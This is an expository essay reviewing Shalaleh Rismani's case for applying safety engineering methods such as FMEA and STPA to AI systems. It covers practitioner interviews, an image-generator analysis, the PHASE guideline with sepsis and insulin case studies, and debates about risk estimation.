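# Shalaleh Rismani's case for applying system safety engineering to AI

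## The safety engineering behind the argument, from the 1940s to 2022

Shalaleh Rismani, a researcher at McGill University in Montreal, argues that engineers should look for the dangers of AI much as they look for the dangers of aircraft and power plants. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) argue in *From Silos to Systems* that harm from an AI system often comes from the way models, datasets, companies and users interact, so a team that checks only the model or only the data will miss much of that harm. They propose using safety engineering, the analyses and management practices industries use to find and control dangers before they cause harm.

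Rismani is a postdoctoral researcher. Rismani's profile page at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, lists safety engineering and risk analysis among the research topics, along with responsible AI (the study of fairness, privacy and other social effects of AI), robot ethics and human-computer interaction. AJung Moon, also at McGill, is a regular co-author. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology and Joshua Kroll of the US Naval Postgraduate School have also applied the same engineering tradition to AI in work without Rismani.

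### Scoring failures one at a time

Safety engineering became a discipline around the Second World War, when military operators saw that many of their losses came from avoidable flaws in design and human factors (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, 2022). One of its oldest tools is Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), which Thomas traces to a 1949 weapons procedure in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (2012). The aerospace industry refined FMEA in the 1960s, NASA used it on Apollo, and by the 1970s it had reached civil aviation and car making. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) still lists it among the basic tools for safety-critical systems.

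The analysts begin with a list of what each part has to do, or of the steps in a process. For each item they write down the failure modes, the ways in which it could fail to do its job. They then record the effect of each failure and score its severity, record the cause and score how often it is likely to occur, and record the existing checks and score how hard the failure would be to detect. All three scores run from 1 to 10, and their product gives the order in which to deal with the failures:

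risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

A train's automatic doors can serve as an example, with invented scores. A sensor reports whether someone is standing in the doorway. Dirt on the lens could make it miss a person, and the doors would close on them. This failure might score 8 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 7 for detection, which gives a risk priority number of 8 × 4 × 7 = 224. The detection score is high because staff inspect the lens only once a month. A door motor that jams with the door shut might score 5 × 3 × 2 = 30, so engineers would address the sensor first. A self-test every morning that cut the sensor's detection score to 2 would lower its risk priority number to 64.

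The detection scale is easy to get backwards, since a high score means the fault is hard to catch. HBK's *Examining Risk Priority Numbers in FMEA*, a vendor's guide, gives the example of a 10 for a cause people are very unlikely to detect. In their 2022 preprint, Rismani and colleagues describe the scale the other way round, from least to most likely to be detected. Following their version can change which fault ranks first. Reversing the scale in the train example changes the sensor's score from 7 to 4 and the motor's from 2 to 9. The products become 128 and 135, so the jammed motor ranks above the sensor that lets doors close on people.

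Multiplying the scores can rank very different failures equally, even when the scales all run in the right direction. A failure scored 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection comes to 60, and so does one scored 3, 4 and 5, though the first might kill someone and the second might not. According to Reliamag's *How to Perform FMEA*, the car industry's 2019 handbook replaced multiplication with lookup tables for this kind of reason.

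### When nothing breaks

FMEA's deeper problem, which better tables would not have fixed, is that it starts from a failure. Software does what its programmers wrote and does not wear out or snap as a mechanical part can. Thomas points out that most software-related accidents go back to flawed requirements, where somebody specified the wrong behaviour and the program carried it out correctly.

Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) collects cases of this sort. The Mars Polar Lander's software was meant to shut off the descent engines when sensors on the legs signalled touchdown. The sensors were so sensitive that unfolding the legs also set them off. Engineers expected that false signal, but nobody had written it into the software requirements, and the program cut the engines 40 metres above the surface. In another case, a rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft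 device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled on a ferry, the devices disabled them as the ferry moved, and the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived.

These cases show the difference between reliability and safety, which people often confuse. Reliability is how dependably a part does its specified job. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, and it is a property of the whole system. A train door that jams shut at an ordinary stop is unreliable but mostly a nuisance, whereas the lander crashed even though its sensors and software did their specified jobs. Analysts who start from failures therefore spend effort on harmless ones and miss accidents in which nothing failed. In a standard FMEA, they also consider failures one at a time, so they miss harm that requires two or more failures together.

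Explaining accidents as failures works no better for people than for software. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, workers reported a successful pressure test when oil was already seeping into the well. They had followed the required procedure, but did not know that earlier tests had clogged a pipe and made a key instrument reading worthless. Thomas, who admits to simplifying a complicated disaster, concludes that the procedure itself was unsafe, so an analyst looking for deviations from it would have found none.

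### Safety as a control problem

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, proposed a different account of accidents in 2004, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, safety is an emergent property, which means it arises from how the parts of a system interact and cannot be found by examining each part alone. Accidents happen when the system does not enforce the constraints that would keep it out of dangerous states. A broken part can cause this, but so can a bad requirement or a misinformed operator. Leveson uses "control" broadly: a valve controls pressure, but procedures, regulators, insurers and workplace culture also control what people do. This is the basis of system safety, the branch of safety engineering that analyses people and organisations along with the machinery. Leveson still argues for this approach in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026),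 which notes that most of the field's tools are 50 to 70 years old.

Much in STAMP depends on the process model, which is a human or machine controller's representation of the thing it controls. The lander's process model showed the craft on the ground while it was still in the air, so shutting off the engines was the correct decision according to that model.

STAMP is a theory of accidents. Analysts apply it to a design using STPA (System Theoretic Process Analysis), a method with four steps. Thomas works through an example about train doors that fits the steps as the later handbook numbers them.

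First, the analysts settle the purpose of the analysis. They name the losses, meaning harm to something a stakeholder values, and then the hazards, states of the system that could lead to a loss. Here the loss is injury to a passenger, and there are three hazards:

- H-1: the doors close on a person in the doorway.
- H-2: the doors open while the train is away from a station or out of line with the platform.
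- H-3: people cannot get out in an emergency.

Thomas leaves inconvenience off the list of losses, so doors that stay shut at a routine stop do not count as hazardous. The people doing the analysis choose which losses to list, and Leveson and Thomas accept any loss that stakeholders find unacceptable, including damage to a reputation or a leak of sensitive information. This flexibility is a large part of the method's appeal for AI, but it is also a weakness, because a group's losses may be left out if nobody involved in the analysis speaks for that group.

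Second, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, through which actions and with what feedback. A door controller sends open and close commands and needs feedback on whether the train is moving, whether it is level with the platform, whether the doorway is clear and whether there is an emergency. An analyst could add the driver above the controller, and the operating company and the regulator above the driver. An arrow from one box to another shows only that a command can be sent that way, and later steps examine whether it is obeyed.

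Third, they go through every command in search of unsafe control actions, which lead to a hazard because a controller gives, withholds or mistimes them in a certain context. There are four ways for this to happen:

| What goes wrong | Example from the train doors | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller withholds a command | It does not open the doors for an emergency evacuation | H-3 |
| The controller gives a command in the wrong context | It opens the doors while the train is moving | H-2 |
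| The command comes too early, too late or out of order | It closes the doors before passengers have finished boarding | H-1 |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | It stops closing the doors before they are fully shut | H-2 |

Thomas formally defines an unsafe control action as a set of four items (S, T, CA, C): the source, the type (provided or not provided), the control action and the context. An example is (door controller, provided, open command, train moving). Negating it gives the requirement that the controller must not give the open command while the train is moving. The notation also exposes contradictions. If giving a command and withholding it both lead to hazards in the same context, no controller can be safe in that context, and the designers have to change something else. Fire on a moving train looks like such a case, because open doors let people fall out and closed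 doors trap them. Thomas suggests giving passengers a way to walk through to the next carriage.

Fourth, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur. If the controller closes the doors on someone, its process model probably has the doorway as clear. The cause could be a failed sensor, which FMEA would also have found, or a signal that arrives late. Or the designers may never have included a doorway signal, in which case there is no part to fail and no line for it in the FMEA table. The analysts must also consider safe commands that never take effect, such as an order to open that does not reach the doors. Each scenario yields further requirements.

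Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. That is a strong claim from two of the method's developers, and the handbook cites workshop presentations to support it. STPA is a worst-case analysis and produces no probabilities, so a team with a long list of scenarios can rank them by the losses at stake, but the method doesn't help it judge which are likely.

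### From train doors to algorithms

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) takes seven lessons from Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* and applies each to AI. Two concern the difference between reliability and safety, which Dobbe illustrates with software that predicts crime. Researchers have proposed metrics to keep such a model's outputs fair. But if the officers who use the model already over-police certain neighbourhoods, they will go on making more arrests there, and those arrests may become training data for the next model. Testing the model alone would not reveal this feedback loop. Dobbe would draw the system boundary to include the police practices that produce the data.

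Another lesson is that probability is often a poor way to think about safety. Developers train most AI models to raise some score, which makes bad outputs rarer without ruling any of them out. So Dobbe looks for constraints outside the model. He requires whatever controls a process to have goals and safety constraints, be able to affect the process and observe its state, and contain a model of the process. Dobbe finds that none of these four conditions was properly met in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud with the help of a risk-classification system. The system used illegitimate inputs, did not represent what an accusation did to a family, and had no safeguards. The diagnosis is persuasive, but Dobbe made it knowing the outcome, and a missing feedback loop is much easier to see afterwards.

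The sixth lesson draws on Jens Rasmussen, another pioneer of system safety, who found that organisations under pressure to cut costs tend to drift towards higher risk. An analysis done at launch becomes outdated, so Dobbe wants audits, accident investigations and reporting systems to keep it current.

Dobbe's chapter is less convincing on large language models. Dobbe calls them unsafe by design because they are so flexible and complex that developers struggle to impose reasonable safety requirements on them, but gives no worked hazard analysis of one. That flexibility is also a problem for STPA, which requires someone to specify what the system must never do. Dobbe concedes that it is naive to expect the strategies to transfer straightforwardly, and adds that formal models of this kind always redraw and impose relations of power.

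In 2021 Kroll set out traceability as a principle for holding computer systems to account. People should be able to trace a system's behaviour back to the choices that produced it and the purposes behind them. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023), which Kroll co-wrote, shows how STPA could provide this traceability. It links every requirement to an unsafe control action, that action to a hazard, and the hazard to a loss that analysts identified at the start.

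The team tried STPA on two kinds of system. One was the machine-learning score that doctors and pharmacists in many US states must consult on a patient's risk of misusing prescription drugs. The team counted 27 jurisdictions out of 51 that used one. The first steps of the analysis showed that the states wanted fewer overdoses, but the score targeted drug diversion, the illegal sale or misuse of prescriptions. A patient turned away by a wary doctor may look for something more dangerous elsewhere. The team notes that prescribing and diversion fell as states adopted these programmes while overdose deaths rose, but trends over the same years cannot show that one caused the other. Earlier research had already found the mismatch, and the team had drawn on research into these scores, so this was not a blind test. They claim that with STPA they found the problem almost at once, while the earlier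 work had taken substantial effort.

The second system was face recognition in criminal investigations, for which the team listed 21 hazardous states and 32 unsafe control actions. The team included the system's developers in the control structure as a controller, with their design decisions as control actions, a step that matters for the rest of Rismani's argument. One such action is defining social and ethical measures of success. If the developers leave it out, that omission is an unsafe control action, just like a door controller's failure to open the doors, and the analysts can trace it forward to a wrongful warrant. The team also calculated that a system that is right 99.9% of the time, used once on each of New York City's roughly 5.4 million adults, would misidentify about 5,400 of them.

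Jatho and colleagues had no direct access to either system or its data, so they worked from manuals, patents, testimony and other public documents. They included an STPA expert on each team and warn that the results depend much more on who takes part than they do in a conventional safety analysis. They did not run FMEA or any other method for comparison. Since the analysts were researchers rather than the companies' own staff, the studies left open whether AI developers would take on this much work.

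## 2021 to 2023: asking practitioners and analysing an image generator

Before turning to STPA, Rismani tried to extend FMEA to cover social harm. In the 2021 paper *How do AI systems fail socially?*, Rismani and Moon proposed a Social FMEA to look for "social failure modes", Millar's term for the ways a technology can fail socially. They tried it on COMPAS, a program that judges consult about whether a convicted person is likely to reoffend. In an April 2022 online talk, *How Do AI Systems "break" Socially and Ethically*, Rismani gave another example, about failures between an AI system and the person working with it.

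Both were small demonstrations. An engineer can usually tell when a train door's sensor fails by looking up what it is supposed to do. But there was no agreed list of social failures, and two analysts could fill in the same table quite differently.

### Five kinds of harm

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, drew up a list of harms from 172 papers and frameworks, and published it at a conference in 2023. It has five categories:

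- Representational harms: the system reinforces beliefs that rank some social groups below others. A search for "unprofessional hairstyles", for example, returned a disproportionate number of pictures of Black women.
- Allocative harms: the system withholds information, opportunities or resources from marginalised groups, as when advertisers use race to decide who sees an advertisement for housing.
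- Quality-of-service harms: the system works worse for some groups. Speech recognition software had a word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.
- Interpersonal harms: the system damages relations between people, or someone's privacy, health or control over their own life. One woman had left a controlling partner when her car's air conditioning turned off as she drove. She later learned that a second person was using the car's app.
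- Societal harms: the system damages institutions, culture or the environment, often through many small effects that add up. Misinformation and electronic waste are examples.

The first three names were already standard in responsible AI. The other two are much broader, and the team made them by combining 66 narrower labels for one and 68 for the other.

An STPA team can start from a list like this when naming losses. Shelby and colleagues admit that the list has gaps, because they searched mainly academic work, most of it written from a Eurocentric point of view, and left out what community campaigners had written. They also warn that a ready-made list can keep people from imagining harms that aren't on it.

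### Thirty practitioners at six companies

To find out whether AI companies would use these methods, Rismani interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022. All of them managed or studied the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and only two were engineers. Rismani and colleagues published the results in 2023 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction.

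The practitioners had different views of what they were managing. Some saw it as harm to users or society, others as breaches of their company's published AI principles, and a smaller number as human rights violations. A product manager said that sociologists think in terms of harm and engineers in terms of failure.

The practitioners usually began by reading about similar technologies and brainstorming best and worst cases. Engineers ran tests, such as comparing a model's results across groups of people, and some managers reviewed how a product team worked. Practitioners from four of the six companies had a formal ethics review, but product teams can ignore an optional review. After launch, the practitioners had no rigorous way to find harms and relied on users, journalists or outside auditors to report them.

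Rismani and colleagues grouped the complaints into four obstacles. One was how companies organise and reward work. Research teams earned credit for papers and product teams for launches, and an ethics review could delay both. People who found a problem often had no power to make anyone fix it, and it was not always clear who was responsible for a check. One product manager did not know whether researchers or product managers should make sure a test dataset was representative.

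Practitioners were also short of time and data. A research manager described having a month to build a dataset for testing a product. The practitioners worried that the people involved were too alike, and an AI ethicist spoke of imposing an American view on products with users worldwide. The remaining obstacle was uncertainty about the systems themselves. One research scientist found it very hard to get people to write down a model of an entire system, and another could not tell whether a serious risk was 10% or 90% likely.

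This uncertainty makes both methods harder to use. The practitioners often could not give the occurrence scores that an FMEA requires, and people who cannot describe a whole system will struggle to draw STPA's control structure.

Rismani introduced each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it with the practitioners for about ten. They strongly agreed that both methods would bring structure to their work. Many already knew something like FMEA, but they thought it gave too little attention to the social setting. They liked that STPA starts with the people affected and what those people value. Some saw that unsafe control actions could correspond to design choices, which a team can still change early on. An ethicist objected that the diagrams would replace social life with poor proxies, and others could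 not see where to draw the system's boundary for something like ecological harm.

General-purpose models worried them more. Both methods require analysts to know roughly who will use a system and for what, but a large language model or an image generator may have many uses, or no settled use yet. Rismani and colleagues share this doubt and leave the question to later research.

The practitioners also doubted that their employers would cooperate. One product manager thought companies would need to hire an entirely new type of person and change their incentives dramatically. The practitioners wanted concrete evidence of STPA's results before exploring it further.

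These are first impressions, since none of the 30 had expertise in safety engineering and a few minutes are not enough to learn STPA. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) allows a few weeks of study even for someone who already works in system safety. The interviews are therefore good evidence about the companies, which the practitioners knew well, but weak evidence about the methods. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reported that it was still unclear whether anyone had used either method on AI in practice.

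Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, had asked people how they already analysed hazards, and were more sceptical. They approached 37 people and interviewed eight for half an hour each: four in industry, three consultants and a university instructor. Only one interviewee described a formal, tracked hazard analysis process, and teams recorded hazards in spreadsheets. Companies outside regulated industries had little incentive to do the work. Some had a reason to avoid it, since a record of a known hazard could make them liable.

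One interviewee had designed a hazard analysis method and tried it at a company, which liked the thinking but found the method too complicated for its schedule. A consultant's client struggled to train its staff in STPA. Another interviewee's team usually left a designer out of discussions about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title". A more hopeful example was a company that paid a bonus to employees who had reported a potential failure that later occurred.

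Martelaro and colleagues concluded that existing methods do not meet practitioners' needs, and set out to design tools that would suit fast-moving teams. Rismani's team found much the same obstacles and also wants better methods, but its interviewees were more positive about existing ones. Part of the difference probably arose because Rismani asked people to imagine using a method, while Martelaro and colleagues heard from a few who had watched a company try one. Eight people found through personal contacts cannot settle the question, but *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) repeats the complaint about time, describing STPA as too slow for rapid development, and proposes that language models support the analysts.

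### Analysing an image generator

The practitioners had wanted to see what STPA could achieve. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues applied both methods to a text-to-image generator, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Rismani and colleagues used the case again in 2024 for PHASE, their adaptation of STPA to AI.

An image generator is a general-purpose model, so the team narrowed the problem to one use, professional art. Fifteen artists from six countries took part in workshops, where they discussed the five kinds of harm. Eight people who had developed, evaluated or managed the release of image generators gave hour-long interviews. The team found it hard to break the model itself into parts, so it analysed three stages around the model:

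| Stage | What the team analysed | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data processing | Filtering pictures and captions to make a training dataset | 22 | 22 |
| Product integration | Combining the model with filters for users' requests and for finished pictures | 14 | 16 |
| Use | A filmmaker making pictures for a client's storyboard | 11 | 9 |

Each column adds up to 47, which is a coincidence. The team covered only some of the steps and commands and did not try to list every problem, so the counts cannot show which method finds more.

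The FMEA scores help show which faults staff might overlook. A missing filter for sensitive data scored 10 × 4 × 2 = 80. A filter that let some sensitive data through scored 9 × 7 × 5 = 315, because the team thought this fault was more likely and harder to notice.

Both methods revealed a problem with the language filter. The team worked from the published data-processing steps for Parti, a Google image generator, one of which removes non-English text. In the FMEA, they asked how each step could fail completely, work only partly, go too far or do something unintended. Under unintended effects, they wrote that the filter could remove English words that are new or used by particular social groups.

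The model would then be trained without captions containing those words, and might be unable to draw what they refer to. New words often come from marginalised groups, so the generator might not work for artists from those groups, who could then give up on it. In the STPA, the same problem appeared as an unsafe control action by the product team, which controls the filter. Someone testing only the finished model could easily miss the problem, because they would not type in words they did not know.

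The late safety requirements came up only in the STPA. In the team's control structure for data processing, a responsible AI team sets requirements for filtering, and a product team designs the filters and chooses how strict they are. The analysts went through the ways the command "set requirements for data filtering" could be unsafe. Under "too late", they wrote that the requirements might reach the product team when it could no longer build in the necessary filters.

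That delay could lead to all three hazards the team had named for the training dataset at this stage: low-quality pairs of pictures and text, harmful content, and too narrow a range of people and things. Even if every filter worked as designed, the model could still learn from pictures the responsible AI team had wanted to remove.

The FMEA did not include this delay because the team had listed six filtering steps, and handing over requirements was not one of them. One row came close by giving the lack of any requirement as the cause of a missing filter. An analyst who added "agree the requirements" as a step could have found the delay with FMEA too. Analysts using STPA are less likely to leave out the handover because they have to draw the teams and the commands between them.

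The finding fits practitioners' accounts from 2022 that ethics staff often sat outside the product teams and that launches took priority. Rismani and colleagues point out that companies tend to keep such problems confidential, so researchers seldom write about them. Some employees may therefore have known about them already. For those employees, the analysis would mainly be a way to get a familiar annoyance recorded as a safety problem that somebody has to fix.

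### How far to trust the findings

Rismani led the analysis, and three co-authors commented on drafts. Four of the six authors had done FMEA or STPA in training or in industry, but none had ten years' experience in safety engineering. The developers and artists supplied information but did not take part in the analysis. Applying one method to one stage took Rismani 10 to 12 hours, so all six analyses took 60 to 72 hours, excluding the workshops and interviews. This is encouraging for companies worried about the time required, although a full analysis would take longer than a demonstration.

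No one checked whether the predicted hazards occurred. The team compared its findings with published research and news reports, but this comparison could hardly have counted against the method, because the team could treat hazards already reported there as support and present any others as new. Someone with access to the language filter could have tested it fairly easily by running it on captions containing new or group-specific words and counting how many it removed.

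Researchers could also check the 2023 predictions against failures found in real incidents. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists such failures, working backwards from public reports of harm. But analysts cannot examine a system's parts or control actions from public reports, so a late requirement would probably stay hidden unless the company let someone look at its records.

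The study also had no comparison with unstructured brainstorming, which many practitioners were already doing. A group brainstorming with the same interviews and 60 hours might have found just as much. Rismani and colleagues write that they followed the FMEA steps strictly and did not rely on the literature to identify failures at the integration stage. But background research on image generators was one of their three sources, and Rismani had already helped to write the taxonomy and interviewed the 30 practitioners. It is therefore impossible to separate what the methods contributed from what the analyst already knew. Both methods found the filter problem, but this means little because the same person applied both to the same material.

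The losses are a weak point as well. The team derived six from what the artists and developers said they valued: loss of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. The paper mentions artists' fears about their livelihoods and about companies training models on their work, but neither is on the list. The analysis also does not cover how the pictures were obtained, because its data-processing stage begins after that. The STPA links harmful training content only to accessibility, quality and reputation. No loss directly covers harm to a person shown in a sexual image without their consent, even though the team discusses that harm in its FMEA.

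### Whether to build it at all

In the interview study, Rismani and colleagues concede that neither FMEA nor STPA can settle whether a technology is good for society. Their example is software that classifies people by gender. Either method might make the software marginally safer, perhaps by showing that it makes more mistakes with some groups, but neither would address the objection that the decision should not be automated at all. The taxonomy lists automated gender classification as a representational harm because it denies people the chance to identify themselves, which it can do even when it classifies them correctly.

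An STPA team could include the objection by listing the loss of that chance among the losses to prevent. Classifying anyone without their consent would then be an unsafe control action, and the system would be required never to do it. For many uses, that means not building the product. But the team would have made that decision when it chose the losses, before the analysis began, and a company that wants to sell the software has little reason to include that loss.

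## 2024 and 2025: a hazard analysis method for AI and a review of existing measures

In October 2024 Rismani and colleagues published PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for using STPA on AI. In a later, much longer version of the paper, they accept that no guideline can make a company list a loss it would rather ignore. But they argue that because the analysts have to write down the losses first, other people can see what is missing and object. This helps only if someone outside the team is able to read the list.

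They developed the guideline from three case studies, which they chose to cover different kinds of machine learning and different roles for people:

| Case | Type of model | Role of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of sepsis in preterm infants (Netherlands) | Linear regression | A doctor makes the final decision |
| Automated insulin dosing for people with diabetes (Canada) | Reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards | The patient has no part in setting the dose |
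| Pictures for video storyboards | Text-to-image generator | An artist uses it as a tool |

The storyboard case comes from the 2023 study of image generators. Both medical systems were still research projects. Rismani relied mainly on a published paper and conversations with the developers for the sepsis system, and on months of meetings with two reinforcement learning researchers for the insulin system.

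### What PHASE changes in STPA

PHASE keeps the four steps of STPA. In the first step, Rismani and colleagues sort losses into three kinds. Safety-critical losses are the traditional ones of death, injury, and damage to property or the environment. Performance-related losses occur when a system works less well than people expect, loses someone money, or damages their reputation. Sociotechnical losses cover other harms to people and groups, such as loss of privacy, creativity or autonomy, and analysts can look for them with a list like the 2022 harm taxonomy. Leveson and Thomas already accepted any loss that stakeholders care about, so the three categories mainly help analysts consider a wider range of losses. The guideline also sets a maximum of ten losses, so a team analysing a widely used product may have to merge or drop some.

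The boundary of the analysis also changes, from the model to a process such as collecting data or using the product. In the control structure, analysts can treat the same component as a controller in one setting and as something being controlled in another.

For the third step, Rismani and colleagues describe three kinds of unsafe control action:

- Functional: the controller malfunctions, as when an insulin pump releases too little insulin.
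- Poor design or misuse: someone makes a bad choice, as when a data team picks the wrong clinical variables.
- Poor coordination: people fail to tell each other what they need to know, as when developers receive incomplete safety requirements.

These categories describe where an unsafe action comes from. Analysts still need STPA's older questions about whether a controller gives, withholds or mistimes a command. Rismani and colleagues add that with AI, the answers often depend more on the social setting than on technical timing. Their insulin case is an exception. They found 17 unsafe control actions for the device in operation, mostly involving too much or too little insulin, and none directly concerned social or ethical risks. Those risks emerged when they examined the design stage, where developers might train the software on simulated patients who do not represent everyone who will use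 it.

In the fourth step, they add loss scenarios in which a system's capabilities change and its safeguards do not keep up, perhaps because developers retrain it or people find new uses for it. They go too far in calling this class unique to AI. Leveson writes that accidents usually follow a change in a system or its surroundings, and recommends watching for signs that the assumptions behind a safe design no longer hold. A system like the insulin software is less familiar, because it could change its own dosing policy during use without anyone deciding that it should.

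Rismani and colleagues claim four advantages for PHASE. Analysts can find hazards that arise from several parts together, including small problems that add up. They consider social causes and harms from the start, can trace a harm back to people who could prevent it, and can update the analysis as the system changes. Tracing works well in the sepsis case, where a wrong diagnosis might go back to a gap in the training data, a badly trained model, a doctor who misunderstands the alarm, or a combination. The claim about updating is based on the method's design, since none of the case studies follows a system through a real change.

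### A warning system for preterm infants

Late-onset sepsis is a dangerous infection that newborns pick up from their surroundings after the first week of life. It looks much like other conditions, and blood tests detect it only when it is well advanced, so doctors often prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, despite the side effects. A hospital in the Netherlands is developing a model to warn doctors before they suspect an infection. The hospital was running it in shadow mode, where the model made predictions but doctors did not act on them. The analysis of its clinical use is therefore about a simulated deployment.

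One path through the analysis looks like this:

| Step | Sepsis example | In the paper? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | An infant dies or suffers injury | Yes |
| Hazard | The physician diagnoses sepsis too late | Yes |
| Control structure | The physician orders blood tests, diagnoses and prescribes, and receives alarms from the warning system | Yes |
| Unsafe control action | The physician does not order a blood test when the infant needs one | Yes, but without a link to this particular hazard |
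| Loss scenario | The system raises no alarm, and the physician takes the silence to mean that the risk is low | Yes, in a general summary |
| Safety requirement | The system must show when it lacks the data for a prediction, and doctors must test any infant with signs of sepsis, alarm or no alarm | No, this is an illustration |

Rismani and colleagues leave safety requirements out of the guideline as beyond its scope, which is a pity because requirements are the part a hospital would use.

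An accuracy test would count the missed alarm as one error among many. It would not show whether the doctor had come to rely on the alarm and so skipped a medical test they might otherwise have ordered, in which case the infant would have been better off without the system.

The control structure depends on whether doctors may ignore the alarm. If they may, the doctor is at the top and the alarm is feedback. If the hospital requires doctors to follow it, the warning system moves above the doctor and the alarm becomes a command. The analysts must then check how it could go wrong, as they would for any other command. The system might raise no alarm when the risk is high, raise a false one, raise one too late, or raise so many that doctors stop paying attention.

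Whether doctors may ignore the alarm or must obey it affects what needs fixing and who has to fix it. If they may ignore it, a false alarm is one possible cause of a doctor's mistake, and better training might be enough. If they must obey it, the false alarm is itself an unsafe control action, and an infant may receive antibiotics that the doctor would not have prescribed. The model and its accuracy are the same in both arrangements, so testing the model would not show which one a hospital has. A hospital could also gradually move from the first arrangement to the second without changing any rule, if doctors came to expect blame for ignoring an alarm that proved right.

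However, the diagram for the compulsory alarm omits the hospital management that would have made the rule. It includes the warning system, the physician, the laboratory and the patient, with the software at the top and nobody above it to hold responsible. Rismani and colleagues left out nurses and parents to keep the analysis simple, but management matters more here because it could withdraw the rule.

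Another hazard arises in the training data. Hospital records contain traces of doctors' suspicions, such as tests they ordered because an infant already looked ill. A model trained on these records may learn to predict the suspicions rather than the disease. It could still score well, because the records used to evaluate it contain the same traces, and then fail to warn of cases that no doctor had noticed. Machine learning developers already know this problem as label leakage, but the PHASE analysis connects such mistakes in the data to an organisational cause, that the data team may not have asked physicians what the records mean.

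The case also shows how easily analysts can leave a loss off the list. The list for the sepsis system has five losses: life or health, time, reputation, privacy and quality. In one loss scenario, the model treats some groups of patients unfairly. The analysts label this as a threat to the fifth loss, which they call "equity", but the fifth loss on the list is quality, and equity does not appear there.

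### Drawing a boundary around a model

STPA analysts normally draw the system boundary around what designers can control. This is hard with a neural network, because developers choose its data, architecture and training goal but do not control what it learns. The people Rismani consulted said they could see little of what their models had learned, so PHASE draws the boundaries around development and use instead.

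For the image generator, the analysts first drew the boundary around all use of the demo, which was too vague for them to tell whether anyone could control a given hazard. They narrowed it to making and sharing one output, such as a storyboard. Within that boundary, an artist writes the prompt, filters screen it, and the artist decides whether to publish the picture.

This gives people something to act on, but it means a general-purpose model needs a separate analysis for each important use. It also leaves the model's internals largely unexamined. If a model had learned something dangerous that did not show in any of the chosen uses, the analysts would probably miss it.

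Control loops also describe human relations poorly, as Rismani and colleagues acknowledge. Physicians and developers who work on a model together do not give each other orders. The guideline represents their exchanges as horizontal arrows, which do not count as control actions. In the third step, analysts examine the control actions, so they can find poor coordination when it leads to a flawed command, such as incomplete safety requirements, but they do not examine the exchanges themselves.

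The results depend heavily on the analyst, who may choose to leave social factors out. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists, and they call for industry standards for a good analysis. SAE, an engineering standards body, now has a standard for STPA in general, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), which sets out the terms, steps and expected deliverables. A regulator could use it to check that a company had completed every step, but checking that the company had chosen the right losses would be much harder.

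PHASE has had little testing. Rismani's team taught a draft to students in a graduate course on the ethics of intelligent systems and introduced it at workshops, then revised the wording after feedback. The guideline is still partly a course handout, as it mentions the students' assignment and includes a leftover note about perhaps putting PHASE on GitHub. A pilot like this can show whether the instructions are clear, but not whether people find more hazards with PHASE than without it. No independent test seems to have appeared since, nor any account of a company using PHASE on a product.

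### Whether to estimate likelihoods

PHASE is no more help than STPA in estimating probability. The guideline suggests that analysts will easily find two to five loss scenarios for each unsafe control action. The clinical part of the sepsis case has twelve unsafe control actions, so the hospital would have 24 to 60 scenarios to rank.

Some decisions need numbers, such as how sensitive to make a sepsis alarm. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of 1,000 infants are developing sepsis. At a sensitive setting, the alarm detects 9 of them and goes off falsely for 99 other infants. At a stricter setting, it detects 6 and goes off falsely for 10. STPA classifies both missed alarms and false alarms as unsafe, so it identifies problems with both settings. To choose between them, the hospital has to weigh detecting 3 more infants early against 89 more false alarms, which requires an estimate of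 how much harm unnecessary tests and antibiotics do.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, want risk estimates for advanced general-purpose AI as well. Probabilistic risk assessment is an established method in industries such as nuclear power, where engineers trace the sequences of events that could damage a reactor core and calculate the probability of each, often from the failure rates of individual parts. A neural network cannot be divided into parts with known failure rates, and advanced AI has little history to learn from. Wisakanto and colleagues add that an AI system may develop new ways of failing, and compare it to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

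They therefore give up on exact probabilities. Assessors begin with features of the system, such as its capabilities and knowledge, and trace how these could lead to harm in society. They then place each risk in broad bands for likelihood and severity, for instance to the nearest order of magnitude, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card. The case for this is that people who decide whether to release a system already guess at likelihood, and writing the guesses down lets others challenge them. With bands, assessors can also put very different risks on one scale.

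Leveson rejects the idea of risk behind such estimates, which is based on the probability and severity of failures. In her view, risk depends on how well a system's controls can enforce its safety constraints. Software that follows a wrong requirement has no failure rate in the ordinary sense. Analysts could still estimate how often the dangerous conditions will arise, but only after someone has recognized the danger.

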